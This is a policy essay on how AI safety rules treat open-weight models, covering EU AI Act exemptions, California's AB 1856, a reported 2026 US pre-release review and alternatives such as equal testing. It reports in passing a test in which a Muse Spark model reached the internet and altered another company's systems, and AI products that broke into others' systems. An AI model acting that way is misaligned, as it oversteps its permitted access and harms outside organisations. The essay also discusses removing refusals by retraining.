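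| US export rule of January 2025 | Published weights | The need for an export licence | Other export law | Nothing the developer could do after publication |

The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices, sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards". A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. It must have a written cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain security problems, but authorities can't fine it.

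This is close to the division of responsibility that Buytaert described for Drupal. A similar category would suit a non-profit research group that publishes models, but it would poorly fit Meta, Amazon or Moonshot, which are commercial companies releasing their own products. These companies publish many of the most capable open-weight models.

The Biden administration's export rule controlled the weights of advanced closed models but excluded published weights, regardless of why the developer published them. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

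Exempting published weights was practical, but it let a company avoid the rule by releasing the restricted weights to everyone, including the countries the rule targeted. Few companies would publish their best model just to avoid applying for a licence, so the exemption was less risky than it sounds. It still shows why an exemption based on developers losing control of weights once they are published needs a separate limit on what developers may publish.

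### California's exemption for distributors

AB 1856, which amended California's age-check law, uses a simple test for its open-source exemption that could cause serious problems in an AI law. Its definition of "operating system provider" excludes anyone who "distributes an operating system or application" under terms that let recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify the software" (LegiScan, *California AB1856*, 2026). Governor Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026 (Mondaq, *California Passes Suite Of Bills Advancing Child Online-safety Push*).

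The clause exempts the distributor as well as the open-source product. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) argues that Microsoft and Google could try to use it, since the wording covers any company that distributes a single qualifying application. The digital rights group EFF had welcomed the exemption in May but wanted lawmakers to clarify the wording, and said it was unclear what would happen if a company put an open-source operating system into a commercial product.

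A court would probably not let Windows escape the age-check law this way, because the law would then cover hardly anyone. Tom's Hardware's *California lawmakers unanimously pass Linux exemption from age-verification law* treats Windows, macOS, iOS and Android as fully covered. The article says it isn't yet clear whether the law covers SteamOS, which combines open-source components with Valve's proprietary Steam program.

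If lawmakers copied this clause into an AI safety law, the literal reading would be much more dangerous. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0 in 2025, so it could claim that its closed models were also exempt from all of the law's duties. The licence test would also be easier to pass than the European one, because it doesn't mention use. The Llama 4 licence lets most people copy, redistribute and modify the model, so it would probably pass in California despite failing in Europe.

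Lawmakers can avoid the problem by exempting a particular release instead of the company behind it. Under the Commission's FAQ, for example, the European exemption applies only if the model itself meets the conditions.

### Exempting by licence, actor or duty

Licences are easy for officials to check, but they don't show whether a developer can carry out a duty. A company that releases a model under an open licence may still control its own hosted service, and a company whose licence forbids military use has no more control over downloaded copies than one that uses Apache 2.0. If an exemption exists because developers can't control downloaded copies, it shouldn't depend on the licence.

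An exemption for certain actors can protect volunteers and small non-profits from costs they can't afford. It makes less sense as a response to dangerous capabilities, since a criminal can use a non-profit's model as easily as a company's.

Exempting open developers from particular duties takes more drafting, but it best answers the objection that safety rules assume closed deployment, because lawmakers can waive only the duties that open developers can't perform. The later text of SB 1047 did this for the shutdown duty. The AI Act also waives particular duties, but open developers could perform the ones it waives.

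### False claims of openness

Critics say companies call their models open to avoid regulation while keeping much of the value to themselves, a practice known as open-washing. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes several ways to do this, such as withholding parts of the technology or its documentation, or limiting access through sign-up forms and restrictive licences. The paper notes that the AI Act didn't define a free and open-source licence, which gave companies room to exploit the exemption. It also reports the complaint that a company can get free labour when outsiders improve technology that fits easily into its products.

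The Commission's guidelines, published a month later, ruled out some of these methods. A company can no longer count on the exemption if its licence restricts commercial use or its sign-up form collects data for marketing. It can still keep its training data and code private, so people who expect open-source AI to let them rebuild a model will continue to feel misled.

The small reward also weakens the complaint. A company that falsely claims the European exemption avoids some documentation and perhaps the need to appoint a representative, which is hardly a reason to give away a valuable model. Most companies that overstate their openness probably care more about publicity and customers. The incentive would be much stronger under a broad exemption like California's, so lawmakers who offer broader exemptions should also require more openness.

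Carelessness about the open-source exemption may be a bigger problem than deceit. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) looked at how publishers on Hugging Face refer to the Act. Its authors suspect that some publishers say little about compliance because they assume the exemption covers them. To qualify, a developer must upload the model under a suitable licence and publish information about it. The paper cites earlier research in which fewer than half of the models on the site had a model card, the page that normally gives such information.

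Many of those publishers may have no obligations anyway. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 operations. Someone who modifies another developer's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. A student who uploads a lightly fine-tuned model would fall far short of that threshold.

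The paper found that, in their statements about the Act, developers who do have duties often claimed compliance or shifted responsibility to users in a few sentences, without explaining how they had complied. The Commission could ask anyone relying on the exemption to name the licence, link to the required information and state whether the model is below the systemic-risk level. This would take an honest developer a few minutes and give officials something specific to check.

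## Whether exemptions hold for systemic-risk models

The EU's exemption for open general-purpose models ends when a model is classed as a systemic-risk model. In August 2026, the American government reportedly left open-weight models out of its voluntary safety review, which covers only the most capable models. The American exemption therefore helps the kind of developer that loses its exemption in the EU.

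### What changes at the European threshold

Losing the exemption adds only the two sets of documentation and the representative in Europe, which an open-weight developer can manage. The exemption never covered the AI Act's heavier duties, such as reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents, which apply to every systemic-risk model.

Developers should know well in advance that these duties will apply. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations. Because companies plan their computing before a large training run, they may have to notify the Commission before the run starts. That would leave them plenty of time to decide whether to publish the weights.

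A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class, but its duties continue while the European Commission considers the argument. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer can try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it can't rely on its safeguards. The capability standard rises as models improve.

This argument could help open-weight developers, because their models usually trail closed ones by some months. But a model well behind the leaders can still be dangerous. If a closed model can help someone make a pathogen, an open model that reaches the same capability six months later makes that help available to far more people, even if closed models have improved by then. The Commission would do better to assess what an altered version of the open model could do. It can already designate a model whose capabilities or impact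 are equivalent to those of the most advanced ones.

### What the American review reportedly covers

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to share their most capable models with the government before release. Participation is voluntary, and government access can last up to 30 days, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The order forbids officials to treat the review as a licensing scheme, according to *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026). The capability threshold is classified, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials will share it with developers only "as appropriate".

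The White House showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August but didn't publish it, so the public knows its terms only from people who attended or heard about the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. During the review, the company would limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Chinese open-weight models are exempt too, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

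The exclusion may not have lasted. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials at the same meeting told companies they were considering adding open-weight models. A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, so outsiders couldn't check whether the exclusion remained.

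| | European Union | United States, as reported in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary |
| Open-weight models | Same duties as closed ones | Left out |
| What brings a model within the rule | Training compute, capability or a Commission decision | Closed source, state-of-the-art capability and a national security risk |
| When the duties apply | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release |
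| Text | Public | Not public |

The United States excluded open models from a review that, as reported, happens entirely before release. At that stage, an open-weight developer has the same control over its model as any other developer, so open models could easily undergo the review. The objection that safety rules assume closed deployment therefore doesn't justify the exclusion.

Officials seem to have had other reasons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that officials seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in the same article that a scheme based on voluntary cooperation was never the right tool for Chinese models. That is probably true, but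 it doesn't explain why the government left out American ones.

Under the reported definition, Meta's Muse Spark could qualify for review only if it were closed, even if an open version were just as likely to break into other people's computers. In Tech Policy Press, Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, described a security test in which the closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2.

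The exclusion also raises a fairness complaint on behalf of closed-model developers, rather than the usual one on behalf of open-weight developers. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, said that a voluntary review of only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*.

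### Why small size and low risk are poor excuses at this scale

Two common reasons for exempting open-source projects, that they are small and that they do little damage, usually don't apply to systemic-risk models.

If a processor carries out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 operations would take a thousand processors about 290 days and cost around $14 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments. A company with that budget can also afford to hire someone to write documentation. There could be exceptions, such as a university consortium with free time on a public supercomputer. Under the guidelines, the consortium's coordinator would usually count as the provider, and a public body could help it with the tests.

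The risk is also higher, since the class is supposed to contain the models with the most advanced capabilities. But the compute threshold is an imperfect guide to capability, because developers needn't count the compute used to train a "parent" model from which their own model learned. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. If a developer did copy much of a stronger model's ability this way, the compute figure would understate what its model could do.

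The Commission also justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models are transparent and valuable to research and innovation. Transparency becomes a weaker reason as models improve, because developers can keep test results private and those results matter more. The value to research and innovation grows with scale, because a more capable model is useful to more people.

American companies already depend heavily on open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60 per cent of American requests through OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. A congressional report found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, partly because of cost (Dille, 2026, *Trade group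 urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

These benefits justify letting developers publish models that pass a serious test, but not letting them skip the test. A developer can't know whether the benefits outweigh the harm until it has tried to find out how harmful the model could be.

### Whether developers leave or stop publishing

Critics of ending exemptions say open developers would face duties they can't meet, and would avoid Europe or stop publishing. The worry about impossible duties is mostly unfounded, since it applies only to recall, where an attempt is probably enough. The limit on risk is a much more serious obstacle, but it is meant to stop some releases.

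Some licences do exclude Europeans. Meta's use policy for Llama 4 withholds the licence from people who live in the EU and companies based there, though they can use products that contain the model. The Chinese company Tencent has published Hunyuan models under a licence that doesn't apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

Losing the exemption at the systemic-risk threshold probably didn't cause Meta's exclusion of Europe. By Meta's account, the Llama 4 models it released use 17 billion parameters for each token and trained on up to 40 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, a common rule of thumb, training took about 4 × 10^24 operations, well under the threshold. When Meta first withheld models of this kind from Europe in 2024, it blamed the unpredictability of European regulation in general. The threat to skip Europe is therefore credible, but these licences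 don't show that the systemic-risk rules caused the exclusion.

Excluding Europe can also move the burden to someone less able to bear it. Under the guidelines, a developer that clearly excludes the EU market isn't the model's provider there. If another company then puts the model into a product sold in the EU, that company becomes the provider. A ten-person startup in Lisbon could owe systemic-risk duties for a model that somebody else trained. Careful startups would choose another model, so the duties would fall on careless ones with little idea what they had taken on.

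There is little sign that developers have stopped publishing model weights. The European duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine a year later. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro three months after that, and Amazon published Ergo in December. This is weak evidence, because a company that decides to keep its weights private may never announce it, and Moonshot may not expect a fine.

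### Which models the European rules reach

Few open-weight models are clearly above the threshold. The best-known example is Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta reported about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 is well below the threshold.

Newer models are harder to classify because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For a model that used 50 billion parameters per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb gives 9 × 10^24 operations. Training on 40 trillion tokens would raise that to 1.2 × 10^25 and put the model in the systemic-risk class. The Commission accepts a developer's own estimate if it is accurate to within 30 per cent, so two good-faith estimates of the same training run could fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

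Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, which have all published some open weights, signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and the Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

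As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public record of a fine or recall request against an open-weight developer. This is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be, because the AI Office promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" that starts with informal contact, and companies may settle problems without any announcement.

Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Llama 3.1 405B never qualified for the exemption, because its licence has the same user threshold that disqualifies Llama 4. The rule that ends the exemption may therefore have affected very few models so far.

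### Developers outside the regulator's reach

On paper, the AI Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Uploading the weights to a public hub for download in the EU counts as placing the model on the market. If Moonshot uploaded a model to Hugging Face, Moonshot rather than Hugging Face would be its provider.

In practice, the Commission has much more power over a company with European customers, staff or bank accounts. It could fine Amazon and expect to be paid. A company in Beijing that sold nothing in Europe could ignore both the fine and the duty to appoint a representative. The Commission also could not make Hugging Face delete copies of the model.

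According to Axios, the American government considered an order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The government can reach these companies more easily than it can reach the Chinese developers. No cloud company could honestly guarantee that a model with trillions of parameters was secure, so the order would have worked much like a ban. A duty to check files, isolate the model and report attacks would have been more reasonable, because a host can do those things.

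### People who modify an open model

After a company publishes a model's weights, someone else may modify the model and make it more dangerous. The Commission treats the modifier as a new provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

The consequences are easiest to see with some invented cases:

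| Modification | Original compute | Added compute | Share | New provider under the rough test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist removes the refusals | 4 × 10^25 | 10^20 | 0.00025% | No |
| A gang trains the model to attack networks | 4 × 10^25 | 10^24 | 2.5% | No |
| A company extends a model just below the systemic-risk threshold | 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 22% | No |
| A company retrains a systemic-risk model at great expense | 4 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 37.5% | Yes, of a systemic-risk model |

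The hobbyist and the gang have increased the danger most, but they are furthest from the limit. The Commission could still use its broader test, since removing the refusals may significantly change the systemic risk. But a rule of thumb is useful only if people can rely on it, and most modifiers will assume they have no duties.

The extended model shows another gap. Its total compute is 1.1 × 10^25, so it would be a systemic-risk model if one company had trained it from scratch. But the modifier isn't a provider under the rough test, and the original developer isn't responsible for another company's additions. The gap affects only models that start between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25, and the Commission could close it by applying the test to total compute as well as the share.

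Real companies may come closer to the limit. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5, according to Uren. Going by Epoch's estimate, the limit for that model would be about 1.9 × 10^24 operations. If a modifier can neither learn nor estimate how much compute the original model used, and the original isn't a systemic-risk model, the limit falls to a third of 10^23, which is nearly sixty times lower. An open-weight developer therefore helps its users by publishing how much compute it used.

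The one-third rule is sensible for honest businesses, since a bank that trains a model on its own letters shouldn't have to run tests for biological weapons. The rule also makes the original developer's tests more important. The Commission makes those who modify a model heavily responsible because the original developer couldn't reasonably foresee how such changes would affect the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effect of lighter changes. Anyone who publishes weights can foresee that someone will remove the model's refusals, so the developer has to count that among the risks of release.

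### Equal testing for open and closed models

Lawmakers have several alternatives to a blanket exemption. To compare them, suppose a company in Seoul has trained a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and wants to publish the weights. The model refuses to help attack hospitals as shipped, but after retraining it is much better at breaking into hospital networks than any model already available for download. The company's annual turnover is €400 million, including €90 million from American customers of its hosted service. It expects publication to bring in another €30 million a year, mostly from support contracts in Asia.

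Under current rules, the American review wouldn't cover this model. In Europe, the company probably couldn't publish the weights and stay within the Code's limit on risk. If it published them anyway, the highest fine would be €15 million, since 3 per cent of its turnover is less than that (€12 million), and the company might decide that the fine was worth paying.

A law on equal testing would require developers to submit any model above a set level of capability for testing before release, as Anthropic has proposed. To treat companies equally, the law should set the same trigger, deadline and limit on harm for open and closed models. Testers would then judge each model with the changes its users could make to it. The Seoul company's model would fail as an open release but might pass as a hosted service if the company could show that its filters and bans worked.

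MacCarthy wants open models to face the same reviews as closed ones. He rejects the argument that this is pointless because users can remove open models' safeguards, replying that people can defeat closed models' safeguards too. That is a good reason to build safeguards into both, but the Seoul company's model would pass any test that left its safeguards on.

Industry has begun to compare open and closed models on the same scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis has built the two companies' list of risks into a public safety ranking. The ranking tests how models handle harmful and legitimate requests. It should help a hospital choose a model for its staff, but it wouldn't replace tests of retrained models.

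Testing alone doesn't stop a release. If complying with the law were voluntary, as it is with the American review, the Seoul company could decline to take part, or fail the test and publish the model anyway.

### Access to the American market

MacCarthy would enforce the test by making compliance a condition of selling a model in the United States. The condition would cover open and closed models, foreign and domestic. The government would ban any model that failed, and hubs and cloud companies would have to stop offering it.

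This would probably stop the Seoul company. It would lose €90 million a year in American sales to gain €30 million elsewhere, so it would keep the weights private or publish a weaker model. But the same threat would hardly affect a company with €5 million in American sales, and wouldn't affect one with no American sales.

MacCarthy accepts that foreign jurisdictions are the weak point, and he wants the United States and China to cooperate on a narrow set of dangers. He argues that the American exemption gives away leverage, because China has less reason to agree to shared safety rules if its open models can enter the American market without review. This is plausible, but the leverage depends on the American government's willingness to cut off models that its own companies use. Heavy use of Chinese models makes that threat harder to carry out, and actual use is higher than OpenRouter's figures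 show because they leave out companies that run the models on their own machines.

The burden depends on how many models fail. If the limit applied only to serious help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, most current models might pass, and businesses could keep using them with more confidence.

### A reward for safe open releases

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes rewarding open-weight release instead. AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models without being sued for collusion. Under the proposal, only companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule would receive it. Each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release.

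The plan would improve on a plain testing law, which can only prevent releases, by giving OpenAI or Anthropic a reason to publish models they now keep private. Customers would then have an alternative to Chinese models. The Institute admits that suitable models would have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to compete but safe enough to publish.

However, a schedule could put pressure on the evaluators. Like Moonshot with Kimi K3, a company that had promised a date might release its model regardless of the test results, especially if it would lose its antitrust protection by missing the date. Congress could reduce the pressure by letting a company substitute a weaker model, or by extending the deadline whenever an evaluator asked for more time.

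The safe harbour would do little about the Seoul company, which could release its model without taking part. If the company did take part, it would have to hold back the failed model and publish a safer one. The safe harbour would work better alongside mandatory testing than in place of it.

### Duties worded as outcomes

Lawmakers could also state what a developer must achieve and let it choose the method. For example, instead of requiring developers to monitor requests, they could require them to look for serious misuse and warn likely victims. The Seoul company could do this by searching public sources, paying for reports of misuse and working with hospitals. Lawmakers could also replace the duty to be able to recall a model with a limit on expected harm that developers must meet without relying on recall. The company would have to make sure it met this limit before publishing the model.

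This wording removes the assumption that every developer has accounts and logs, but developers that have them keep an advantage. A host can still use bans to stay under the limit, while the Seoul company would have to filter its training data, publish a weaker model or keep the weights private.

Much also depends on how strictly lawmakers word the outcome. A rule that nobody may ever use the model to attack a hospital would work as a ban, because no developer could promise that. Jay Clayton, who leads the Trump administration's new task force on AI, came close to this language in October 2026 when he said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026). He was talking mainly about AI systems that had broken into other organisations' systems while their own developers were running them.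 The principle is easy to defend in those cases, but much harder to apply to a developer whose published model a stranger has retrained and used for a crime.

Clayton's task force is considering mandatory incident reports and has 120 days from 4 October, until about 1 February 2027, to make its recommendations. If it recommends outcome duties, it should say which outcomes a developer must answer for after someone else has changed the model. A fair rule would hold developers responsible for dangers they could have found by testing. The Seoul company could have learned before release that a little retraining made its model good at attacking hospitals, so it should answer for publishing the model. It should not have to answer for an attack that relied on a method no competent tester would have tried at the time.
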